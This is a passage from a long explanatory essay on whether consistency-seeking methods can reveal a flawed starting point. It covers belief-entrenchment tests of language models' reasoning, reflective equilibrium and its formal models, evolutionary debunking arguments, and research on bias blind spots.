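The same researchers mixed mathematics with political value claims, hoping that the methods would show high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the political claims. Confidence was about equal on both. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the answers that revealed them here. They did not test the original method of Wen and colleagues, which may be more reliable, but the poems give little reason to expect it to favor truth over a more prominent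 pattern.

Coherence training can correct scattered mistakes when most of the labels already follow the right concept. It can even overcome common misconceptions, presumably because human writing also contains plenty of corrections. But if the labels settle on the wrong concept, the same training removes the exceptions that might have revealed the error.

### Can anyone predict how a belief will change?

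The checks so far compare answers with one another. Another approach is to watch how an opinion develops. Someone who expects to be 80% sure of a claim tomorrow should be 80% sure of it today, so good Bayesians can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test of models' reasoning. They had a second model read the text and estimate how strongly it supported a claim at different points. Over many questions, they then fitted the line

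change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief that starts at 80% rises to 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% falls to 17%. The reasoning pushes beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

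They tested six models with different instructions on three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts of real events, 0.09 for questions about whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.10 for opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

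For forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with worse predictions, so the test detected something that harms accuracy. No such link appeared for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are so noisy. The Reddit opinions had no right answers to compare against, so the higher score there is only a reason for suspicion.

The score can also be positive when the reasoning is good. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that claims it rates at 70% are true 90% of the time. Good reasoning would then raise most of those ratings, which would make the beliefs more accurate but also make the score positive. You can tell from a positive score that the first answer and the later reasoning don't fit together, but not which of them is at fault.

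The score misses some serious errors. If a model's reasoning raised every belief by ten percentage points, M would be zero and the increase would show up only in the constant. Someone who also checked the constant would notice that error. But they would not notice a problem with a model that stated its final opinion at once and never changed it, because both numbers would be zero however wrong the opinion was.

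## Can moral reflection end in a consistent but wrong view?

Moral philosophers cannot test themselves on questions with known answers, and their dominant method, reflective equilibrium, is a search for consistency. Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of logic. People keep a rule if it yields inferences they are willing to accept, and they accept an inference if it follows from rules they are willing to keep. When a rule and an inference conflict, they drop whichever they find easier to give up. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed the wider version that most defenders of the method now prefer.

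### Three judgments and a trolley

Rawls began with considered judgments. These are moral views that someone holds with confidence and has formed while calm, well informed and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Suppose a person has three of them:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
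3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The person then looks for a principle that explains these judgments. "Always save the greatest number" explains the second but conflicts with the other two. "Let five people die if saving them requires killing someone" explains the first and third but forbids diverting the trolley. They could look for a subtler principle, perhaps one that lets people redirect an existing danger but not create a new one. Or they could decide they were wrong about diverting the trolley. They keep adjusting principles and judgments until the two agree.

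In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments, with only minor changes. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology or economics. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley cases famous, once thought that the bystander may divert the trolley. She changed her mind in 2008, arguing that someone who would not turn it on themselves has no right to turn it on the workman instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and argument, so a wide equilibrium is an ideal that people can only approach.

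Daniels added that the outside theories must have some support of their own. Suppose someone feels strongly that nobody should be very badly off, and also accepts the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. If they accept the theory only because it helps to justify the feeling, it fits the feeling but adds no support, because it has no support apart from the feeling itself.

### Bad judgments in, bad judgments out

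In the early 1970s, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer complained that people's moral intuitions often come from prejudice, religious education and dogma they have never examined. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given any reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief matches how credible the belief is, so fitting such beliefs together might only produce a coherent fiction. He later compared the method to a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Coherentism has the same problem with factual beliefs, which can fit together and still be false, like those of the town that thinks its bishop was hanged.

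The error is easier to see in logic. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people commit the gambler's fallacy, believing that after a run of heads a coin is due to land tails. They may accept this as a general principle and also make the predictions that follow from it. Their principle and predictions are then in equilibrium, but both are wrong.

Rawls's conditions filter out judgments that people make in anger or for profit, but not ones they hold calmly and sincerely. In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath asked what happens if someone's considered judgment is that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. If this person is well informed and confident, and follows every step of Rawls's method correctly, they may still end up with principles that support random killing. Kelly and McGrath concluded that a flawless use of the method can leave someone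 with an unreasonable view. If a defender admitted only reasonable judgments at the start, the test of reasonableness would exclude the killing, and the search for equilibrium would contribute nothing.

Requiring confidence can even make matters worse. Someone with far-right convictions may also feel a faint attraction to equality, without being sure what it involves. Rawls's filter would keep the convictions and discard the attraction, which might have been the only thing able to change their mind.

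The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has imagined two alien societies that reflect carefully and still go wrong. In one, the Knobheads grow a bony lump on the forehead from the age of five, and their whole social order depends on it. One child in twenty never grows a lump, and the adults kill these children. Their philosophers know of moral principles that forbid this, but the Knobheads are so sure the killing is right that they revise the principles instead.

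The Hedons start with the view, common on Earth, that a full life with some suffering is better than constant mindless pleasure. Then they come to admire the simplicity of the theory that only pleasure matters, and they give up their original view. They agree to wipe themselves out and turn their planet over to happy cows.

The Knobheads keep a judgment they should have revised, while the Hedons revise one they should have kept. Trusting their first judgments more would help the Hedons but make the Knobheads worse, and trusting theory more would do the opposite. Defenders of reflective equilibrium also disagree about how much weight initial judgments deserve. Michael DePaul allows people to abandon nearly everything they started with, as someone might after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a weak presumption in their favour, because people could otherwise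 make any theory coherent by ignoring whatever does not fit. Schwitzgebel concludes that the method works only if people's strongest commitments are usually their best ones. That seems right, but people cannot find out whether their strongest commitments are their best by checking how well their commitments fit together.

### What defenders reply

Beisbart and Brun (2024) answer in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that critics often expect too much of the method. People can be justified in believing something false, and no method could turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. Some bad starting points also never lead to an equilibrium, so a person who starts from one of them has not justified anything.

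They accept, though, that a good method should help people find beliefs that are unjustified given everything else they know. Seeking a wide equilibrium can help people find such beliefs when they have a theory that bears on the mistake. For example, probability theory implies that a coin is never due to land tails, and many people who once found the gambler's fallacy tempting have corrected themselves.

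Psychology can help in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. A philosopher who knows this can look at the cases in several orders and distrust any judgment that changes. But the Knobheads' judgment about the children never varies, so this test would not detect a mistake in it. A theory about how they came to hold the judgment might give them reason to doubt it, but only if they trusted the theory more than the judgment.

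Another reply, from Beisbart and Brun, is to require that some of the commitments in the final equilibrium have credibility that does not come from fitting with the rest. Their reason is that coherence can only strengthen credibility that beliefs already have, as Goodman and Israel Scheffler granted in the 1950s and C. I. Lewis had said of witnesses. Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which commitments have such independent credibility to theories of perception, memory, intuition and so on. They also think that normal people judge credibility reasonably well, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume this.

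Any account of moral knowledge needs an assumption of this kind. But the Knobheads would also assume it about themselves, and they would be mistaken. It is also unclear how much independent credibility is enough. Beisbart and Brun call this question vital, but they leave it to formal analysis and assume it has a good answer.

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium respond by changing the aim of the method. They say it provides the kind of justification people need to understand a subject through a theory, rather than the kind they need for knowledge. A theory's simplicity, scope and ease of application then count alongside its accuracy, and people may have to trade one for another. A scientific theory can still provide some understanding after researchers have replaced it. If understanding is the aim, the possibility that an equilibrium is false is not a serious objection to the method.

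This makes the method easier to defend but less useful for finding errors. A Knobhead philosopher could understand Knobhead morality very well through a simple, far-reaching theory that organises all of it. That understanding is valuable, but it doesn't establish whether the society's moral beliefs are true, and the children's lives depend on whether they are.

### Is the method irrelevant?

In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson sets three tests for a theory of how to do ethics. It should answer the main doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed, settle the main disputes about how to conduct it, and be plausible in the face of objections. McPherson argues that Rawls's theory fails all three.

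The first failure arises from Rawls's description of his method as a kind of psychology, which studies people's moral conceptions and sets aside the search for a correct theory of right and wrong. If the goal is only to describe, prejudice is no obstacle, because one can describe a prejudiced outlook accurately. But an accurate description of Knobhead morality does not settle whether to kill the children. If describing people's views is only a step towards finding out what is right, the doubts about prejudice return at the next step.

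A wide equilibrium has trouble with the second test because it can accommodate any criticism. When Singer argues that philosophers should not rely on intuitions about particular cases, a defender of the method can add his argument to those they are already weighing. McPherson and others object that the method incorporates such disputes without settling them.

T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, admits that the charge of emptiness is largely correct. But he says the method does exclude declaring any class of judgments authoritative or inadmissible before reflection begins. This is a real and fairly attractive commitment, but it also means that nobody can rule out the Knobheads' judgment in advance.

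### Reflection by computer

For decades both sides argued about a method that nobody had described precisely. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. The model has a list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of arguments that link them. A person's position consists of their commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The program gives each position a score:

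Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

Account measures how well the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles with many consequences, and faithfulness is higher when more of the starting commitments survive. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The program finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

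The last two terms in the formula prevent trivial solutions. Without faithfulness, a person could pick any theory and change all their commitments to match it. Without systematicity, they could keep every judgment unchanged and call the list a theory.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to the three trolley judgments. The only general principle on the list is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. The program adopts this principle and reverses the judgment about diverting the trolley, as Thomson did. With Freivogel's weights, the scores are as follows:

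| Position | Account (weight 0.55) | Systematicity (0.35) | Faithfulness (0.10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the general principle and forbid diverting the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Keep all three judgments as separate principles and reject the general one | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |

Faithfulness is 1 − (d/n)², where d is the number of starting commitments the person has dropped or reversed and n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. Here it is 1 − (1/4)² ≈ 0.94. Systematicity is 1 − [(p − 1)/c]², where p is the number of principles in the theory and c is the number of consequences, including the principles themselves. The three separate principles also imply that the general principle is false, so they have four consequences and score 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

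No term in the formula depends on whether diverting the trolley is really wrong. If someone starts with a single consistent principle and exactly the commitments that follow from it, all three measures equal 1, whatever the principle is. Suppose a person starts with only two commitments, that the judge may have the innocent person executed and that the general principle is therefore false. They already have a perfect score, and the program will never change their commitments.

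Beisbart and colleagues first tried the model on a list of seven sentences. When the starting commitments contradicted one another, the program dropped the one that was hardest to combine with the rest. Another set of starting commitments was consistent but fitted two incompatible principles equally well, so the program had to choose between them at random. The same person could therefore have ended up with either of two opposed views. In a test with 500 random starting points, the process reached a position with the highest possible score, by the model's own standard, 95% of the time.

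Freivogel tested how much the result depends on the starting point, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments with two random starting points for each. About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, meaning that the commitments exactly matched what the theory implied and no other position scored higher. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) both led to the same one. Reflection also made the paired positions more compatible. Only 7% of the starting pairs could be combined without contradiction, compared with 31% of the end pairs.

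In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. This is a good answer to critics who say the method leaves people where they began. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence on the list was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation. The scoring rule made this inevitable, because the starting points included each sentence together with exactly its consequences, and that combination gets a perfect score if the sentence does not contradict itself.

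The 870 starting points lead to only 22 equilibria. Freivogel attributes this increase in agreement to systematicity, which everyone in the model values to the same degree. A shared preference for simple theories would make people's views more alike whether or not the truth is simple, so the increase need not be progress towards the truth. The Hedons show what can happen if the truth isn't simple. Freivogel also chose the weights because they made full equilibria common, and the randomly generated sentences have no content. The simulations can therefore show how often people would agree but not how often they would be right.

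The simulated people never talk to one another. Freivogel suggests that if real people reached drastically different conclusions, they should suspect that some of them had not finished reflecting. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a whole community in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found it surprisingly hard for the members to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reached one. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but the Knobheads would not disagree about the children, because they all start with the same conviction and are more certain of it than of anything that might count against it.

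### By what standard is the outcome wrong?

Schwitzgebel says that his examples assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, killing the children would be wrong even if every Knobhead still approved of it after perfect reflection, just as a 51 cm board is 51 cm long whatever a stretched ruler reads.

Constructivists hold that moral truth depends in some way on people's own values or reasoning. On one version, what a person ought to do is whatever follows from their own values once they are fully informed and perfectly coherent. Ideal reflection then cannot give the wrong result, because there is no separate standard for it to meet. Real reflection can still go wrong, because people may be misinformed about the facts, reason badly, overlook a conflict between two of their values or stop too soon. Some of these failures leave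 no contradiction behind, so a constructivist can also accept that a coherent view may be mistaken.

Whether the Knobheads are mistaken would then depend on what else they value. If they love their children and would be horrified to see anyone killed for any other feature of their looks, ideal reflection might well end the practice, and their present view would be an error by their own standards. But if the practice would survive ideal reflection, this kind of constructivist has to say they are not mistaken.

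Sharon Street accepted this consequence in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, which discusses people she called ideally coherent eccentrics. One, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose values are fully consistent. Another, invented by Derek Parfit, cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Realists use these characters to argue that a person can be coherent and still be wrong about what matters.

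Street replied that a creature who was really like this would be very different from any human being. Our sense that he must be making a mistake comes from experience with ordinary people, so it is a poor guide. Her view also allows everyone else to stop Caligula, since their own values give them plenty of reason to. This reply is reasonable for a being nobody has ever met, but harder to accept for the Knobheads, who are much like us apart from one terrible conviction.

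Joe Carlsmith raised a different difficulty in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. Many people who reject realism say that they should value what an idealised version of themselves would value. But a person can be idealised in many ways. One version might have read every book, another might have lived for a thousand years, and a third might have become much kinder, and these versions might disagree. The actual person could choose between them, but that choice would depend on their current values, which are the ones they hoped to improve. Carlsmith concluded that people cannot leave everything to an idealised self, and at some point have to decide for themselves what to care about.

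The same plan for reflection can lead to different conclusions. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a commenter considers someone who intends to learn as much as possible before working out what is right. They could start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest. If their true values are whatever the process produces, those values would depend on which subject they read first.

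### Factoring a large number

Another comment in that discussion uses arithmetic to argue that people can endorse a process of reflection and still get their own values wrong. In its example, someone asks you for the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long. You soon find 2 and 7, then search for a century with the best method you know and find nothing more. You conclude that the number is 2 × 7 × A, where A is a huge prime. The other person then suggests dividing by a number B, which works and shows that your answer was wrong.

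The same person then offers you more information, written on a swinging pocket watch. The watch hypnotizes you, and you wake up convinced that the number is 2 × 2. The best process you could think of missed something crucial, and being open to outside help also made you vulnerable to hypnosis.

Mistakes in factoring are easier to detect than this story suggests, because a quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose someone splits 182 into 2 × 91 and thinks that 91 is prime. If it were, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, even if the person doesn't know that they are 7 and 13. A similar test would have exposed the mistake about A long before the century was over. Nobody knows of a comparable test for values that would show a conclusion is unfinished without first showing what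 is missing.

A commenter who rejects moral realism replies that the analogy with factoring fails for a more basic reason. A number has the same prime factors however people look for them, so they can judge a method by whether it finds those factors. If a person's values are simply what their reflection produces, there is no separate answer for the reflection to miss. The commenter still finds the comparison partly right, because people don't yet know which process they would endorse, and finding out partly means discovering who they are.

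Another participant in the discussion doubts that people have true values covering every situation. People know what they care about in familiar circumstances, but in strange ones they have to extend their values, possibly in several equally good ways. The reply is that some ways are still illegitimate. A process of reflection should reject slavery and keep people out of cults, even if it does not matter exactly how libertarian they become.

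Both sides therefore need some way to distinguish learning from hypnosis. This is easy in the story about factoring, because 2 × 2 is 4 and anyone can see that the original number was much longer. With values, people have to decide which influences count as reflection and which as corruption, and they use the standards they started with to do so. If those standards are bad enough, they may mistake hypnosis for learning.

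## Can knowing where our beliefs came from reveal a flawed starting point?

The person who wakes up convinced that the long number is 2 × 2 could recover without doing any arithmetic, by remembering the hypnotist's pocket watch. A belief that came from hypnosis deserves less trust, whatever it is about. Learning where people's values came from might therefore reveal errors in them, even though values can't be checked with a quick calculation. The Knobheads, imaginary aliens who kill children who have no lump on the forehead, might begin to doubt the practice if they learned how they had come to approve of it.

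### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind concerns the origin of all human values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs it at realists about value. It has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that the two are related.
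3. If they are unrelated, most of our judgments about value are probably false, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If they are related, it must be because grasping those truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But biologists have a better explanation of why people value what they do.
5. Realists must therefore accept either that most of their values are probably wrong or that they rely on bad science.

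Street supports the first step by pointing out that a creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would soon run off a cliff. People nearly everywhere think they should protect their own lives, favour their children over strangers and return favours. She thinks selection shaped simpler inclinations, some of which chimpanzees share, and that these influenced people's moral judgments. She doesn't claim that the judgments themselves are inherited. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants. She admits the details are speculative.

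In the third step, Street compares us to people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. In the fourth, she answers Derek Parfit's suggestion that selection favoured our ancestors for responding to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for speed. Street thinks that the judgment "I should help those who help me" works more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgment links a situation to a useful response, and would be just as useful if it were false.

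Street concludes that realism is mistaken, not that our values are. But her third step matters to anyone who hopes that reflection can correct a bad start. A realist might say that centuries of careful thought have corrected our inherited values. Street replies that we can only judge some values by others, so if nearly all of them are contaminated, nearly all the values we would use to correct them are contaminated too.

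That is too pessimistic as a general rule. People judged the first thermometers by touch and ended up with instruments much better than touch, but touch was roughly right to begin with. If our first values had no connection with the truth, we would have no reason to expect reflection to bring them closer to it. Even then, Street's argument would show only that most of our values are wrong, without identifying any to give up.

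### Judging morality without moral beliefs

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolution can't give us this kind of evidence against morality as a whole. She separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that, given our evolutionary history, we have no good reason to think our moral beliefs are true. The other is that this history gives us good reason to think they are mistaken.

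The first argument depends on the principle that nobody can rationally keep a belief without a good reason to think it true. The reason must also be independent of the belief. Otherwise Parfit could reply that evolution led us to believe that pain is bad, and since pain is bad, evolution led us to a true belief. But hardly any belief could meet this requirement. As Alston pointed out, nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them, so under this principle we couldn't rationally keep anything we have learned through them, including the theory of evolution.

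The second argument requires evidence of actual error, so we need to know that what helped our ancestors reproduce differs from what is right. Most people think it does, and Vavova gives racism as an example. Suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, but discriminating against them is wrong. That it is wrong, however, is itself a moral belief. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we can't appeal to it, and for all we know morality consists of exactly what evolution favoured. If we keep some of them, we can use them to argue that evolution led us to many correct ones, but the beliefs we keep may have the same bias.

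We can distrust a random process without knowing the right answer, but we still rely on some knowledge of the subject. Someone who learns that their belief about the capital of Mongolia came from a roulette wheel should give it up, even if they know nothing else about Mongolia. They know that a country has many towns and usually one capital, so the wheel would nearly always be wrong. Street makes a similar comparison when she says that the number of possible value judgments is huge. Her comparison works only if most of them, such as a duty to jump off cliffs, were serious candidates for the truth, and deciding that takes moral judgment.

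Vavova sums up her view as the "Inverse Rule of Debunking": the more an argument calls into question the beliefs we would need to evaluate it, the weaker it can be. She considers this good news for realists, but it also means that this kind of argument can't provide evidence of a bias that affects every moral belief. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, she argues that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have one but can correct ourselves. This leaves open the possibility that we are badly wrong and have no reason to worry.

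### Narrower targets

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution to challenge a smaller group of beliefs. Most people would divert the runaway trolley but would not push the large man off the bridge. Greene and Singer suggest that people recoil from pushing because our ancestors long lived with hand-to-hand violence, while railway switches are new. The age of a method of killing has no moral importance, so they think we should distrust the reaction.

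Vavova thinks the evolutionary explanation adds little here. People who see no moral difference between the two killings already have a reason to doubt their reaction. Without that reason, the evolutionary explanation casts doubt on too much, since the concern for others that makes people want to save the five may have evolved too.

The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* give a version of the argument based on psychology. Moral intuitions come from fast mental processes that give up some accuracy for speed. These intuitions work well enough in familiar situations but will be wrong in some unfamiliar ones, so principles built on them will predictably contain errors. The notes add that nobody can yet say much about which cases these are. A person who accepts the argument would therefore know that there are errors but not where to look.

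Vavova's example of a debunking argument that should work comes from hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more interview calls than similar ones with African American-sounding names. An employer who reads this has good reason to distrust their feeling that Emily would suit the job better than Lakisha. They can also correct the error by covering the names.

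The study works like turning a spirit level end for end, because changing the name changes the effect of the bias but not the candidate's ability. The employer can recognise the result as a bias because they already believe names have nothing to do with ability. An employer who believed that race determined ability could read the same figures and see nothing wrong.

### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. This separates statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that depend on what the world is like. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. One can set out Cohen's worry as follows:

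1. He accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford, and would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.
2. Where he studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.
3. Apart from his views on the distinction, he has no reason to think Oxford the better guide.
4. He should therefore be less confident that he is right.

Explaining a belief doesn't always cast doubt on it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. White traces Cohen's worry to disagreement, since equally able philosophers reached the opposite view. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that people could have the same worry when nobody disagrees. If everyone in a population discovered that a dictator had brainwashed them, their agreement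 would not reassure them. Evidence about the origins of beliefs therefore has an advantage over comparing different people's judgments, because it can expose an error that everyone shares.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks that what Cohen should conclude depends on how his education affected him. If the two universities teach the same standards of argument, but students at each are not critical enough of their own professors, Cohen is like a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices how high the plane is. Lack of oxygen can ruin a person's reasoning while leaving them relaxed and confident, so the pilot should trust the calculation less, even if it happens to be right.

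Elga explains this as a tension within the pilot's own beliefs, between her answer and her views about how to reach one. The altimeter reading is useful evidence that she may have broken her own rules, but it doesn't expose a flaw in the rules.

Now suppose that each university teaches different standards and its students apply them perfectly. Elga says Cohen then has no special reason to doubt himself. He has only the general worry that some sets of beliefs are coherent, stable and unjustified, which he could have had without thinking about Harvard.

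### Possible error and probable error

Vavova disagrees with Elga about many such cases because she thinks learning about an influence can give us reason to believe an error is probable, not just possible. She imagines a volunteer who watches a video, reads some data and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The volunteer then learns from an email that half the volunteers saw hidden cues in the video that made them misread the data.

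Numbers make the effect clearer. Suppose the cues favoured pet therapy and convinced everyone who saw them, while the other volunteers judged correctly 90% of the time. If the therapy was as likely to work as not, a convinced volunteer who knows all this should calculate

P(works | convinced) = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / [(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)] = 0.95 / 1.5 ≈ 0.63

Before the email, they would have said 90%. They can correct their confidence without learning whether the therapy works, but only because they know which way the cues pushed and how strongly. Vavova notes that people can't generally correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them.

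She therefore rejects the rule that people should lower their confidence unless they have good independent reason to think they are right. Her own rule is that they should lower it only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

| What someone learns | Should they lower their confidence, on Vavova's rule? | On the rule she rejects? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the volunteers in their study saw misleading cues | Yes | Yes |
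| Their whole life could be an illusion | No | Yes |
| Evolution influenced all their moral beliefs | No | Yes |

By Vavova's rule, Cohen should probably worry. He thought the two universities were equally good, but one of them must be misleading its students, and it could be his. He could stop worrying if he had separate evidence against Harvard, for example that its professors were much more charismatic and so more likely to persuade students with bad arguments.

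Vavova and Elga agree that learning about an influence doesn't require a person to change their mind if it affects everything they could use to judge it. Vavova imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to reason with, so her rule doesn't require him to change his mind. Elga imagines twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents tossed a coin to decide which treatment each would receive as a baby. Jill's treatment makes arguments for God seem more persuasive, and Jack's makes them seem less persuasive. The treatments also affect how the twins respond to learning about them. Elga thinks Jill can still reasonably stand by her considered view, because otherwise no reasonable person could find out that chance had shaped their way of judging.

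This may be fair to Jill, who has no other judgment to use. But Jack can defend the opposite view on the same grounds, and they can't both be right about whether God exists. Vavova's rule is sensible for everyday life, since the alternative would make people doubt everything. But it lets people keep their beliefs when they have no evidence of error, and a flaw in their starting point may be the reason they have none.

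Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, also describes less extreme "gray cases", where learning about an influence on a belief worries someone without justifying giving it up. Yarandi argues that the person can still have a practical reason to do something. Cohen, for example, could have spent a year at Harvard.

### The record of past moral errors

A society can also consider how often people have been wrong before. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it, because most other societies have done so. He also argues that a society can go badly wrong in many ways, such as by being mistaken about which beings matter or how to punish criminals, so we are probably making at least one such mistake even if each is unlikely.

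Suppose a society is 95% sure of its answers to each of 15 unrelated moral questions. The probability that all 15 are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the society is probably wrong about at least one. But this calculation gives it no reason to change any of its answers, since it is still 95% sure of each. If earlier societies were just as sure and were often wrong, 95% is probably too high. The society can then lower its confidence, but it still won't know which answers to change.

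Judging the past also requires moral standards, and people use their own. Knobhead historians might be horrified to discover that their ancestors had let some children without lumps grow up. They could follow Williams's reasoning, conclude that their own society was probably doing something just as terrible, and start searching for children they had missed.

Williams's conclusion holds up quite well despite this difficulty. If our present standards are about right, many past societies made serious mistakes, which is evidence that we do too. If our present standards are badly wrong, we are probably making serious mistakes now. Either way, the historical record supports the claim that we are wrong somewhere, even though we can't rely on it to find the error.

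If a society's values changed at random, its past would still seem to lead towards its present values. So the fact that moral history looks like progress to many people doesn't show that societies learn and that the past is therefore a poor guide to the present. Suppose a person tosses a coin every minute and takes one step east or west depending on the result. The average squared distance between where they are now and where they were *k* steps ago is *k*, which is 100 for a hundred steps ago and 25 for twenty-five steps ago. The person therefore typically seems to have been approaching their present position all along.

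We can recognize some past mistakes without relying on our present moral views. Courts once executed people for raising storms by witchcraft, which nobody can do. Such cases are good evidence that a whole society can be confident and wrong about a matter of life and death. But these mistakes were factual, and people can test facts about storms in ways they can't test basic values.

### Looking inward

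Examining our own minds may not reveal our biases. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, Stanford students compared themselves with other students on personal qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then described this common bias and asked the students how accurate their own ratings were. Among those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest and only 24% said they had been too generous. Pronin and colleagues called this failure to see one's own biases the "bias blind spot".

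Intelligence doesn't seem to help people recognize their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave students problems that reveal common errors of judgment, and asked how prone they and other people were to each error. Students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot, meaning a tendency to rate themselves as less prone to the errors than others. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

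In a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, only one of 661 American adults rated themselves as more biased than average. Unless a few extremely biased people raise the average, many of the others must be wrong. Comparing their answers reveals an error that few of them could find by introspection, but it doesn't show who made it.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that findings like these show that reflection is much less valuable than philosophers have thought. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) reconstructs two arguments from Kornblith's book. Both assume that reflection is valuable only if it reliably leads to the truth.

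The first argument is that reflection is reliable only if people can identify the reasons for their beliefs, and that they often can't. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display about four times as often as those at the left-hand end. When asked why, the shoppers mentioned the knit or the workmanship. People who act on a hypnotist's suggestion also invent respectable reasons for what they did.

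The second argument is that reflection is reliable only if it changes people's beliefs for the better, and that it seldom does. People remember evidence for their views better than evidence against them, and accept it more quickly, so they often finish reflecting with the same beliefs and more confidence in them. Kornblith thinks much of what passes for critical reflection is really self-congratulation.

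Ambardekar answers the first argument with two detectives who wrongly suspect a butler. Neither knows what his suspicion is based on, and both are prone to inventing reasons for it. The first suspects the butler because of racial prejudice. When he asks himself whether he has good reasons, the prejudice keeps him from seeing how weak his evidence is, so he doesn't change his mind. The second goes through the evidence again, without asking why he suspects the butler, and realises that the butler's employer planted some of it. He has corrected his mistake without discovering its origin, so people don't always need to know why they believe something to improve on it. But a fresh look at the evidence is little help to someone like the first detective, whose bias also affects how he weighs it.

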